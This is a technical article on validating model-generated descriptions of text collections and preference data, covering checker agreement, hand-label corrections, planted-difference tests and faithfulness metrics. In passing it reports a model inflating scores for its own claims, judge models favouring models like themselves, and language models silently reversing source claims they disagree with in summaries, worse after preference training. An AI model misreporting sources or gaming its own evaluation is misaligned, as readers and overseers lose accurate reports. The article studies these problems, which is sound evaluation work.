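D5's checker was a version of Flan-T5, a small model by today's standards. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested 13 newer models. The three researchers, all doctoral students, took one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 political science studies. They and the models labelled 100 texts per concept, following the same written instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

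On the seven concepts where the students agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the students averaged 0.28 and those same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The concept mattered more than the choice of model. The students' alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. (They had no training or discussion beforehand, so an experienced team would probably agree more.)

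Clearer definitions can improve agreement. When the researchers rewrote one vague set of instructions with explicit rules for mixed cases, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models also agreed more with the students. A claim such as "preferred answers are warm" therefore needs a definition of "warm" before anyone counts the warm answers, and that definition should accompany the claim.

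Other recent results are similar for clear properties, though headline figures can make a checker look better than it is. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports 92% accuracy for models deciding whether a text shows ambition or envy. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a model judged whether 191 generated texts showed a described effect. Compared with a person's judgments, it had a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.92. Recall is t, but precision isn't 1 − u, so u has to be worked out from all three figures. They imply that about 118 of the texts showed the effect, and that the model also saw it in about 13 of the other 73, so u is about 0.18. This checker would report a true V of 0.20 as about 0.16.

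Raw agreement is even less informative when a property is rare. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gave three models the same prompts for labelling answers. For one property, nearly every label was "no", so the models agreed on a high percentage of answers even though they disagreed about which ones deserved a "yes". Averaged across all the properties, their Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.118.

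Pope and colleagues ran their pipeline with three different checkers to test how much the choice of checker affects the list of accepted claims. The table shows the average number of accepted claims per set of prompts.

| Change to the model | Qwen3-Next | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 52.7 | 53.3 | 44.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 29.3 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
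| Unlearning | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

All three checkers found the most differences after distillation and the fewest after unlearning, so the broad conclusion doesn't depend on the checker. However, the choice of checker does affect which claims are accepted. Switching from Qwen to Gemini halved the number of claims accepted for knowledge editing. When Qwen and GPT-5-nano rated the same 50 claims about answers to the BOLD prompts, their ten highest-scoring claims had eight in common for knowledge editing, but only three for unlearning.

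### When the checker shares the proposer's misreading

A proposer might call answers "warm" because they contain emoji and exclamation marks. If the checker judges warmth by the same cues, it will confirm the claim on every held-out sample, even if human readers find those answers no warmer than the others. This shared error is most likely when one model does both jobs.

In the side experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the model proposed several claims for each pair of groups and scored them itself. The team then trained it to produce the claims that had scored highest. The model's average score for its own claims rose from 0.22 to 0.37, but the crowdworkers' score for them rose only from 0.07 to 0.10. The training produced somewhat better claims, but most of the apparent improvement was in the model's own scores and not in the crowdworkers'.

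Using a different model as the checker, as Pope and colleagues do, is sensible but offers limited protection, because the two models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models overrate weaker models because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or family, but it also appeared for other models.

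Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much independent evidence a panel of judges provides. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Their ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93% on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. These three judges from three companies were therefore equivalent to only 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. They were choosing the better of two answers, and errors on a plain predicate like "cites sources" may well be less correlated. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* similarly found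 that, on rubric criteria, two different kinds of judge made many of the same errors and agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a claim is true as people would understand it. Disagreement is more useful because it can show which texts a person should read. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed most about the texts that people also disagreed about.

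### Correcting the count with a hand-labelled sample

People can reveal a shared misreading by labelling only part of the dataset. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method that measures the checker's error on a small hand-labelled sample and then corrects the full count for that error.

A team using this method first settles on the claim to test and defines the predicate. The team then draws a random sample of held-out pairs, and people label both answers in each pair without knowing which one users preferred or what the checker decided. The checker labels every held-out pair, including those in the sample.

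For each pair, let Z be 1 if people find the property only in the preferred answer, −1 if they find it only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The average of Z over all pairs is V. Let g be the same value according to the checker. With L hand-labelled pairs and U others, and with a bar marking an average, the estimate is

V̂ = λ·ḡ_U + (Z̄_L − λ·ḡ_L)

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives this form, in which λ sets how much weight the checker gets. We can take λ = 1 for now. Because the sample is random, the checker's average in the sample (ḡ_L) and its average elsewhere (ḡ_U) estimate the same number, so the checker's bias cancels even if its errors differ between preferred and rejected answers.

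Suppose the company now has 10,200 pairs with the same true shares as before, and people label 200 of them. On the other 10,000, the checker finds a difference of 0.16 for citing sources. In the sample, people find sources only in the preferred answer in 66 pairs and only in the rejected answer in 24, so Z̄_L is 42/200 = 0.21. The checker's average for those 200 pairs is 0.15. The corrected estimate is

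V̂ = 0.16 + (0.21 − 0.15) = 0.22

The confidence interval depends on how much people and the checker disagree from pair to pair. Say that Z is one higher than g in 26 of the 200 pairs, one lower in 14, and equal in the rest. The variance of Z − g is then 40/200 − 0.06² = 0.196. The variance of g is about 0.44, so

standard error = √(0.196/200 + 0.44/10,000) = 0.032

The 95% interval is 0.22 ± 1.96 × 0.032, or 0.16 to 0.28. The table also includes the claim about warmth. The checker is 25 percentage points more likely to call an answer warm if it is the longer of the two.

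| Claim | True V | Checker alone | Hand labels alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cite sources | 0.20 | 0.16 (0.15 to 0.17) | 0.21 (0.12 to 0.30) | 0.22 (0.16 to 0.28) |
| are warm | 0.01 | 0.06 (0.05 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.09 to 0.11) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.08) |

The checker alone gives the narrowest intervals, but both miss the true value. The combined method confirms the claim about sources but finds no good evidence for the claim about warmth. For sources, hand labels alone would require about 400 labelled pairs, instead of 200, to match the combined method's precision.

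A better choice of λ narrows the interval further. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) gives the best value as the covariance of Z and g divided by the variance of g, limited to the range 0 to 1. For sources this is about 0.74, which reduces the margin from 0.063 to 0.057. If the checker's answers are unrelated to people's, λ falls to about zero and the estimate depends only on the hand labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) shows that precision can also depend on whether we keep the checker's probabilities or only its yes-or-no answers.

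The required sample size is worth calculating before labelling starts, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for this. With λ = 1, a margin of 0.03 for the claim about sources would take about 1,000 labelled pairs, five times as many as in the example.

Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, uses the same idea but makes the chance of selecting each text explicit. It replaces the checker's label Ŷ with

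Ỹ = Ŷ + (R/π) × (Y − Ŷ)

Here Y is the human label, R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the chance that the text entered the sample. If π is 2%, each sampled text represents 50 texts. When the checker labels a sampled text 1 and a person labels it 0, the text gets a value of 1 − 1/0.02 = −49, which offsets similar mistakes in texts that nobody read. Individual values can look strange, but their average is right. Because the formula accounts for π, a team can sample doubtful texts more often, as long as it sets the chances in advance and every text has some chance of selection.

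Both corrections make real differences easier to miss. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using only 100 human labels gave about 10% false positives, compared with 30–40% for mixing human and model labels without a correction. For a rubric, it is probably better to miss more real differences than to accept more false positives, since leaving out a weak but true criterion usually does less harm than rewarding a false one.

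### When the human labels are wrong

These corrections treat the human labels as the truth, so any mistake the labellers make consistently ends up in the result. Some predicates need expert readers. Zhong and colleagues note that recognising psychedelics in accounts of drug use takes medical training, and that deciding whether a contract grants an irrevocable licence takes a lawyer. Using non-expert labels to correct a good checker's estimate could make it worse. Crowdworkers may be unreliable even on simpler concepts. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, they agreed with the doctoral students much less than the models did.

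Stereotypes cause a harder problem because they can make errors more common in one group than in the other. In D5's comparison of happy moments, suppose that a fifth of both the women's and the men's accounts really mention family. If raters expect women to write about family, and wrongly see it in 10 percentage points more of the women's remaining accounts than of the men's, that would produce the whole difference of 0.08. Hiding the writer's gender may not help, since the text often reveals it. One possible test is to change details such as "my husband" to "my wife" and see whether the labels change.

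Some texts may have no correct label. Nakamura and colleagues suggest counting these texts both ways and reporting the range. Suppose that 44% of preferred answers and 43% of rejected ones are clearly warm, and that another 15% of each could reasonably be labeled either way. The share of warm answers is then between 44% and 59% for preferred answers and between 43% and 58% for rejected ones, so V could be anywhere from −0.14 to +0.16. The extremes assume that readers label all the doubtful preferred answers one way and all the doubtful rejected ones the other way, so a definition that everyone applies consistently would usually narrow the range. Without such a definition, collecting more labels won't settle whether preferred answers are warmer.

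## How can one tell what the description left out?

All the tests so far check claims that somebody has already written. They can't detect a difference that the proposer never mentions, so a description can pass every test and still omit what its readers most needed to know. Kempf and colleagues concede this gap in their own measures, which score only the differences that a method reports.

Researchers can measure omissions by planting a difference in the data and checking whether the system reports it, or by estimating how much the two collections differ in total and working out how much of that difference the description covers.

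### Planting a known difference

The English and French collections that Zhong and colleagues generated in 2023 are part of a test called SynD5. The test has 300 such pairs of collections, each with a planted difference to describe and a more obvious one as a distraction. The system returned one description per pair, and another model, Claude-v1.3, judged whether that description meant the same as the planted difference.

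| Proposer | Goal and checker | Checker only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

These models are long out of date, so the scores are only a baseline. They also reflect more than omission. Without a checker, the system returned one of its candidates at random and scored 8% with GPT-4, so about one in twelve of GPT-4's candidates was right. The system collects 60 candidates per problem, so on average nearly five of them were right. For many problems, the list probably contained the planted difference but the checker ranked the distraction above it, so a test for omissions should cover the whole list.

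Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs on Wikipedia articles and congressional bills that people had already sorted into narrow topics. They labelled a text positive if it belonged to any of the five most common topics, asked for five claims, and paired each claim with the topic it fitted best. The average F1 score was 0.58 for Wikipedia and 0.67 for the bills, and it fell to 0.47 with fifteen Wikipedia topics. Two of the five Wikipedia claims were exactly right. The others were a little too narrow or too broad. One, for example, described New York highways when the topic was roads across the Northeast. BERTopic missed one topic, battles, completely and made more than one claim about state highways.

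Later benchmarks are harder. On HypoBench, a 2025 benchmark with 194 datasets, the best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is also old now. It found 38.8% of the hypotheses, according to *CrossTrace* (2026). *Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, a benchmark with 351 effects planted in 15 large data tables. One effect might be that customers are more likely to leave once 47 days have passed since their last purchase. The best system recovered 51% of the effects, and the coding agent Claude Code recovered 39%.

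The best system missed 172 effects. In 53 cases it never found the right variable, in 87 it found the variable but got the form of the relationship wrong, and in 32 it got the size wrong by more than 10%. So it had partly noticed more than two-thirds of the effects it missed. The data here were tables rather than texts, but a proposer could easily make the same kind of mistake with preference data, for example by noticing that sources matter but missing that they matter only for factual questions.

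A system could also find every planted difference by reporting many differences, real or not, so the test needs some cases with nothing to find. *DiffSpot* (2026), which tests whether models can spot changes between two images of a web page, includes 500 identical pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 found 31.2% of the real changes and reported a change in only 0.4% of the identical pairs. Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reported changes in 9–13% of the identical pairs.

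### Thirty-six planted personas

Pope and colleagues planted differences in a model's behaviour by telling a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer like a certain kind of person, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone interested in acquiring power. They compared the copy with the original for 36 of these personas, four times each. For each one, their pipeline wrote claims about 35 groups of prompts on other subjects, and a judge model decided whether each accepted claim named the persona.

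At least one claim named the persona in every run, but this is an easy standard to meet with 35 claims. If the judge wrongly said yes to one claim in 20, and its mistakes were independent, it would report a success in about 83% of runs even if every claim was wrong. The persona turned up in 65% of the prompt groups on average, which is a more useful result.

The pipeline produced an accepted claim for nearly all the groups (98.8%), but in about a third of them, the difference it reported passed the held-out test and wasn't the one the team had planted. These claims had an average AUC of 0.90, so a reader could not have told from their scores that the main difference was missing.

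The rate varied from 88% of groups for wanting to influence the world to 10% for opposing LGBTQ rights. Pope and colleagues think the model tended not to play that last role, so there was little to find. Other personas, such as a supporter of gun rights (46%), appeared only when the prompts touched on related subjects. Oddly, prompts about opposing LGBTQ rights were among the best at revealing other personas, which is a good reason to use a wide range of prompts.

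### Two altered models

Kempf and colleagues compared two kinds of method on the same answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model reads every pair of answers and lists the differences, which the method then groups and summarises. The other is the SAE method of Jiang and colleagues. Kempf's team applied both to two altered models, whose main change it already knew, and to two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

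| Difference | Language-model method | SAE method |
|---|---|---|
| harmful financial advice (altered Qwen) | reported | reported, as oversimplified or overconfident advice |
| much shorter answers (altered Qwen) | reported | missed |
| assumes the user is a woman (altered Gemma) | missed | missed |
| more tables (Gemini preview) | reported | reported, as more pipe and hyphen characters |
| more mathematical notation (Gemini preview) | only implied | reported |

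The harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of pairs, so a proposer that read 20 pairs would have missed it about half the time. This method read all 1,000, which probably included around 34 examples.

As a side effect, the training cut the average answer length by 86%, from 495.8 tokens to 68.1, and the SAE description omitted this. One likely reason is that the SAE method records whether a feature appears anywhere in an answer, and shortness doesn't appear at any particular word. This can't be the full explanation, because the same method did detect shorter answers from the altered Gemma model, apparently through a feature for the end of a text.

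On average, the two methods' claims were about equally accurate, frequent and interesting, though the language model's were more abstract. Each method found something the other missed, so comparing their lists is an easy way to check for omissions, except those common to both.

The assumption about gender was one such case, so the team checked whether it had appeared in the answers at all. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it. The team collected 200 answers to each of these from both the original and the altered model. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. The training had worked, since the assumption does appear with questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?", but the prompts rarely brought it out. A fair test has to confirm that a planted difference shows up in the texts before it counts a description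 as having missed it. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for such hidden changes in the scores a model gives to each possible next token, which can shift even when the answers look the same.

### Are planted differences like natural ones?

Planted differences are probably easier to find than natural ones, mainly because they tend to be larger. In SynD5, at least 60% of the texts in each collection have the planted property, whereas the natural differences that Zhong and colleagues described in detail had a V of 0.08 to 0.16. Claims about planted personas had an average AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the claims that Pope and colleagues accepted about real changes to models. Similarly, Kempf and colleagues found that both methods' claims averaged above 87% accuracy on the altered models, but only 63% (language model) and 72% (SAE) on the two Gemini releases.

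A planted difference also usually starts out as a sentence. Somebody wrote "interested in acquiring power" before the model acted on it, so that difference has a short, accurate description, which a natural difference may lack.

If a model proposed the effects that a summary should report, another model may be able to guess them without running any analysis. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the effects in OpenHypBench, and a Claude model that couldn't run any analysis recovered 33% of them, compared with 38% for AutoDiscovery, an agent built for finding hypotheses. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) objects more broadly that controlled synthetic settings lack some of the complexity of real observations.

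A system that misses differences planted in a dataset will very likely miss natural ones of the same size, but recovering most of the planted ones is only weak evidence that it will find small or unusual natural ones. Planting differences is a more useful test when it is done on the dataset people want described and the differences vary in strength. *What's the Difference?* (2025) splits one set of texts in half and edits the halves by fixed rules, so that the edits are the only systematic difference between them. It also varies how often some of the edits occur.

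The company with the chat assistant could similarly shuffle its preference labels, add a friendly sign-off to 20%, 10% or 5% of the answers now labelled as preferred, and check at which percentage the description stops mentioning the sign-off. At 5%, a proposer that reads 20 pairs would see at most one added sign-off in about three draws out of four.

### Measuring the whole difference

Planting measures what a system tends to miss, but it can't tell us how much is missing from one particular description of real data. For that we need the size of the total difference. A standard measure is the *total variation distance*, or TV:

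TV = the largest value of |P_A(S) − P_B(S)| over all sets S of possible texts

Here P_A(S) is the chance that a random text from A belongs to S. The texts that satisfy a predicate form one such set, and V is the difference between that set's shares in A and B. So no predicate can have a V larger than TV.

This still holds if truth comes in degrees, so that T(x) can take any value from 0 to 1. V is then the sum of T(x) × (p_A(x) − p_B(x)) over all texts x. The sum is largest when T is 1 for every text more likely in A and 0 for every other text, so a yes-or-no predicate still gives the largest V. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) proves the general version.

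We can't calculate TV directly for real texts, because a sample contains only a tiny part of what could have been written. But we can train a classifier to tell the collections apart. "The classifier assigns this text to A" is itself a predicate, even if nobody can put the classifier's reasons into words, so its V can't exceed TV either. Let BA be the classifier's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on texts from A and its accuracy on texts from B. Then

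TV ≥ 2 × BA − 1

*Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) gives the same bound in terms of the classifier's error rate.

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of model A's held-out answers, and 10% of model B's, as coming from A. Its V is then 0.8, so TV is at least 0.8. If the best claim in a description has a V of 0.2, that claim covers at most a quarter of the total difference. With 1,000 held-out answers from each model, sampling error is small, and we could be 95% confident that TV is at least about 0.78. Michel and Näf (2020) develop more refined bounds of this kind in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* and interpret them as the minimum share of samples that point to a difference.

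The other three-quarters could be many small differences that add up, rather than one large omission. Suppose each claim in the description is true of 60% of A's answers and 40% of B's, independently of the other claims. One claim alone has a V of 0.2. A majority vote of five such claims assigns 68% of answers correctly, for a V of 0.37, and matching the classifier would take about 40 claims. A fair test therefore compares the classifier with the whole description, combining all the claims in one simple model.

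Imprecise wording can also account for part of the gap. In the invented preference data, users want sources for factual questions but not for other requests, so "cites sources" has an overall V of only 0.20. Adding that condition gives the predicate "cites sources if the question is factual and leaves them out otherwise", which is true of 78% of preferred answers and 44% of rejected ones, for a V of 0.34.

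Movva and colleagues measured an omission of this kind in real data. An earlier study had produced five claims about which news headlines get more clicks, and human annotation had supported each one. Together, they predicted the more popular headline with an AUC of 0.59. Adding 15 claims from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant alongside the original five. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.50, so the original five claims, though each was supported, achieved less than half the improvement over guessing that the full list did.

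For preference pairs, the share of correct picks takes the place of balanced accuracy, and an ordinary reward model can serve as the classifier.

The bound's main weakness is that it can reveal an omission but can't rule one out. A classifier that is three percentage points less accurate than the best possible one understates TV by 0.06, and nobody knows how accurate the best possible one would be. If a description does as well as the classifier, both may have missed the same thing. A large gap between the classifier and the description isn't always important, since the classifier may rely on something trivial, such as a stray space at the end of one model's answers.

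One way to look for what a description left out is to remove what it already explains and search again. After accepting each claim, the best system in *Searching for What Matters* subtracts the variation in the outcome that its claims predict. Without this step, it recovered 39% of the planted effects instead of 51% and produced 69% more duplicates.

With the invented preference pairs, the company could set aside the 44% in which only one answer cites sources and train a classifier on most of the remaining 560. If the classifier picks the preferred answer clearly more than half the time on the pairs held out from training, something other than the presence of sources must matter, and the proposer can read those pairs to find out what it is. This wouldn't work for SynD5's English and French collections, because no two texts from opposite sides share a language. The researchers would have to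 translate everything into one language before looking for other differences.

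## Do faithfulness metrics for document summaries work for whole datasets?

Most faithfulness metrics for single-document summaries measure what LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* calls grounded factuality, meaning whether a given document logically supports a statement. This works for a claim about one text, but checking a claim about how often something happens across 2,000 texts requires a count, which the standard metrics don't provide.

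### Four ways to check a sentence

Suppose a bank customer writes, "The app works well, but they charged me $12 without warning." A model summarises this as "The customer likes the app but paid an unexpected $20 fee." Four kinds of metric could detect the wrong amount.

*Entailment* metrics use a model trained to predict whether one text implies another. The model takes the review and the summary sentence and returns a probability, which should be low here because the review doesn't imply a $20 fee. FactCC (2020) and SummaC (2022) are early examples.

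*Question-answering* metrics generate questions from the summary and answer each one twice, once from the summary and once from the source. For example, if a review says the customer paid $12 and the summary says $20, the question "How much did the customer pay?" gets two different answers, and the metric marks a mismatch. QAGS introduced a version of this method in 2020.

*Atomic-fact* metrics split a sentence into the smallest statements that can be true or false separately. Here, the four statements are that the customer likes the app, paid a fee, didn't expect the fee, and paid $20. The review supports three of them, so the score is 0.75. FActScore (2023) scored biographies this way.

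A *language model as judge* simply reads the review, the summary and some written instructions, and returns a verdict or a score.

FActScore checked facts against external evidence rather than a source document, and some current work still does this. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses FActScore and three similar metrics to compare human and machine summaries, and all four rely on external knowledge. Such metrics can't test a dataset description, because external sources such as encyclopedias don't describe the contents of a company's preference pairs. They can also penalise a summary for accurately reporting a document's errors.

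### How well do detectors agree with people?

The LLM-AggreFact benchmark has 29,320 test claims from eleven datasets, each labelled by people as supported or unsupported by a document. It ranks detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject, so guessing scores 50%. In mid-November 2026, the best published detector scored 79.45%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.51% for a system that puts questions about each part of a claim to several models. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, and its 0.06-point lead is well within the margin of error. Progress has been slow. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) reports 77.4% for a leading detector of the time, on the benchmark's validation set.

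GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and rejected 77.2% of unsupported ones. If 100 of 1,000 summary sentences were unsupported, a detector with these rates would flag 77 of them and 163 of the 900 supported sentences, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

Detectors' accuracy varies more on harder examples. *FaithBench* (2024) collected challenging summaries, on which detectors were right only about half the time. Seven months later, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on the same benchmark, using the model o3-mini-high with a prompt designed for the task.

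The human labels may also lower the scores. Benchmarks usually assume that people call a summary faithful only if every sentence is. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested this by having five language models judge summaries sentence by sentence. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels matched the average of the sentence verdicts better than they matched the lowest verdict for all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five. In one part of LLM-AggreFact, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful. A reviewer checked 28 of the flagged sentences and found 22 unsupported.

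A more lenient detector can therefore agree better with people. Leniency is particularly risky when the description will become a rubric, because a reader who approves all ten claims because nine are right also approves one false criterion.

A detector that judges individual claims accurately can still misestimate how common errors are. Godbole and Jia found that two detectors had the same balanced accuracy on interview summaries, but one understated the room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points and the other overstated it by 11.2.

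### Why one supporting text isn't enough

Many detectors can't read a long document at once, so they split it into pieces and keep the best result:

A(d, c) = the largest value of A(dₖ, c) over all pieces dₖ

A is 1 if the detector finds that the text supports claim c, and 0 if it doesn't. This makes sense for a single document, because one mention of a fact is enough to show that the document states it. The rule can still miss claims that combine information from distant passages.

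A metric that checks each claim against one piece of the source at a time fails badly when the pieces are separate texts in a dataset. In the invented chat-assistant data, 60% of preferred answers don't cite sources, so "Most preferred answers don't cite sources" is true. But no single answer implies it, so the metric rejects it.

False generalisations can pass just as easily. Users chose the shorter answer in only 400 of the 1,000 pairs, so "users prefer shorter answers" is false. But a detector that counts any one of those 400 pairs as support gives the claim the highest score. It also gives the highest score to "users prefer longer answers", because of the other 600 pairs.

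The detector's own mistakes make this worse as the dataset grows. If it wrongly sees support in 1% of texts, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in n texts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 100 texts this is 63%, and with 1,000 it is above 99.99%. On a large enough dataset, the rule will accept almost any claim, even one that is true of none of the texts.

Claims of absence have the opposite problem, because there is nothing to quote. The claim that no preferred answer refuses a request can only be supported by searching the answers and finding no refusals. If a random sample of n answers contains none, we can be 95% confident that the true share of refusals is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 answers. Even if there are no refusals, a checker that wrongly flags 1% of answers would leave somebody about ten to read in every 1,000.

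Models are also poor at recognising that information is missing. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, asked 39 models the same questions with and without the information needed to answer them. Most tended to answer either way. Without that information, Gemma 4 31B still answered 23% of the questions, and Qwen3.6 27B, with reasoning switched on, answered 57%. A model asked what reviewers say about fees might likewise describe complaints that nobody made.

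The other families of metric have the same problems. A question-answering metric can't determine from any single answer what share of preferred answers cite sources. Splitting "most reviewers complain about fees and delays" into atomic facts produces two claims about most reviewers, which are as hard to check against one review as the original. A judge model could read many reviews together and consider proportions, but only if prompted to. *Decomposed Opinion Summarization with Verified Aspect-Aware Modules* (2025) prompts its judge for the percentage of a summary's opinions that the reviews clearly support, so an opinion with one supporter can count as much as one with fifty.

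Models sometimes turn one person's opinion into a broader claim. *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (Bhaskar, Fabbri and Durrett, 2022) shows a summary that attributes one hotel guest's complaint about the location to "a few reviewers". For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM about up to 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok. The tools rarely invented names or numbers, but they turned attributed opinions into general statements, such as by presenting one senator's view of TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as uncontested fact.

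### Counting support across many documents

Research on summarising reviews offers better measures. Bhaskar and colleagues check separately whether any reviewer said what the summary states and whether the summary reflects what most reviewers said. For the first, they take the highest entailment score that any review sentence gives a statement. For the second, they count the review sentences that score above 0.75.

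They tested this on hotels with 100 reviews each, using a system that summarised groups of sentences and then summarised those summaries. The share of statements with at least five supporting sentences fell from 46.2% after the first round to 41.0% at the end, while the share with none rose from 18.7% to 22.8%. Statements could lose support in the same way when a system condenses many partial descriptions of a dataset into a short list.

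The count is still a rough measure, correlating at only 0.29 with the researchers' own ratings of faithfulness. It also ignores how many reviewers the summary says held an opinion. The entailment model handled wording like "the reviewers said" poorly, so the team first had GPT-3.5 rewrite each sentence as plain judgments. A rewrite such as "the location was poor" omits whether the summary attributed that opinion to a few reviewers or to most.

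Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, turns support into a score for the whole summary:

prevalence = the average, over all statements, of τ × ρ × (share of reviews that imply the statement)

τ is 0 if the statement, such as "it is a shoe", follows just from having bought the product, and ρ is 0 if an earlier statement already implies it. Otherwise, each is 1. Without these terms, a summary could score well by being trivial or by repeating its most popular point.

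For products with eight reviews each, human summaries scored 0.22 to 0.24 for prevalence, and sentences picked at random scored 0.18 to 0.19. A summary assembled to raise the score reached 0.47. Human summaries are therefore a poor standard for prevalence, probably because people don't count while they read.

Malon also checked which metrics could tell whether one review supports a statement. SummaC had a balanced accuracy of 80%, compared with 60% for a question-answering metric, which used questions like "What type of shoes run a bit narrow?" That question is about the shoes and presupposes the opinion that they run narrow.

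A summary can get a high prevalence score by leaving out every minority view, so a high score doesn't show that the summary is faithful. Later work compares the summary with the actual distribution of opinions. *REFER* (2025) has one model estimate how common each opinion is and another check the summary against those frequencies. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) instructs the scorer to assess how common the summary implies each opinion is, which opinions are missing, and whether any have been reversed or diluted.

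Another way to look for missing views is to ask the people who hold them. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 people each wrote their opinion on a public question and then rated how well a summary of other people's answers represented it. General-purpose language models were poor substitutes for these raters, as their scores never correlated above 0.4 with the human ratings. A small model trained on the ratings did better, and the researchers used it to test 18 summarising models. The summaries consistently under-represented minority positions.

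These ideas carry over to preference data. Suppose a model describes the invented chat-assistant data like this: "Preferred answers usually cite sources, are shorter and never refuse a request." The company first splits the sentence into claims. It then gives each claim a quantity, before looking at any results, and counts over held-out pairs. (Imagine that there are 1,000 of these, with the same shares as before, and that three preferred and 20 rejected answers refuse.)

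| Original wording | Claim with a quantity | Count | Corrected description |
|---|---|---|---|
| usually cite sources | more than half of preferred answers cite sources | 400 of 1,000 | 40% of preferred answers cite sources, against 20% of rejected ones |
| are shorter | users chose the shorter answer in more than half of pairs | 400 of 1,000 | users chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs |
| never refuse | no preferred answer refuses | 3 of 1,000 refuse | 0.3% of preferred answers refuse, against 2% of rejected ones |

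All three claims are false as stated, but the first two would pass a check that required only one supporting text. These counts assume a perfect checker, so counts from a real checker would need correcting with a hand-labelled sample.

Finally, the company links each claim to examples and counterexamples. For the claim about sources, it could show five random pairs in which only the preferred answer cites sources and five in which only the rejected answer does. Readers could then see what the checker counts as a source and where the pattern fails. The pairs should be chosen at random because people can find convincing examples even for a false claim.

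### When a model disagrees with its source

A summary can also go wrong because the source conflicts with what the model learned in training. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of short documents to measure this. The two documents in a pair are identical except for their main claim, which models tend to accept in one version and reject in the other. Both versions present the claim as the finding of a large study. A model summarises each document, and a judge model decides whether the summary reports the claim unchanged. Adding a separate disclaimer is allowed. The measure is

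FaithGap = share faithful when the model agrees − share faithful when it disagrees

Every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, and reported the claim faithfully in only 66.7% of the documents it was expected to disagree with. The gap was close to zero on political and moral topics, where the team expected models to have no confident view. Larger models often had larger gaps. For example, Llama 3.1 had a gap of 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 at 70 billion.

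For some models, the team could measure the gap after each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO) on preference pairs, and finally a stage that uses rewards a program can check.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |

DPO also made the errors harder to notice. On safety-related documents, the 70B model stated the opposite of the source, without signaling the change, in 6.2% of cases before DPO and 46.9% after. Hedging, which a reader might spot, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

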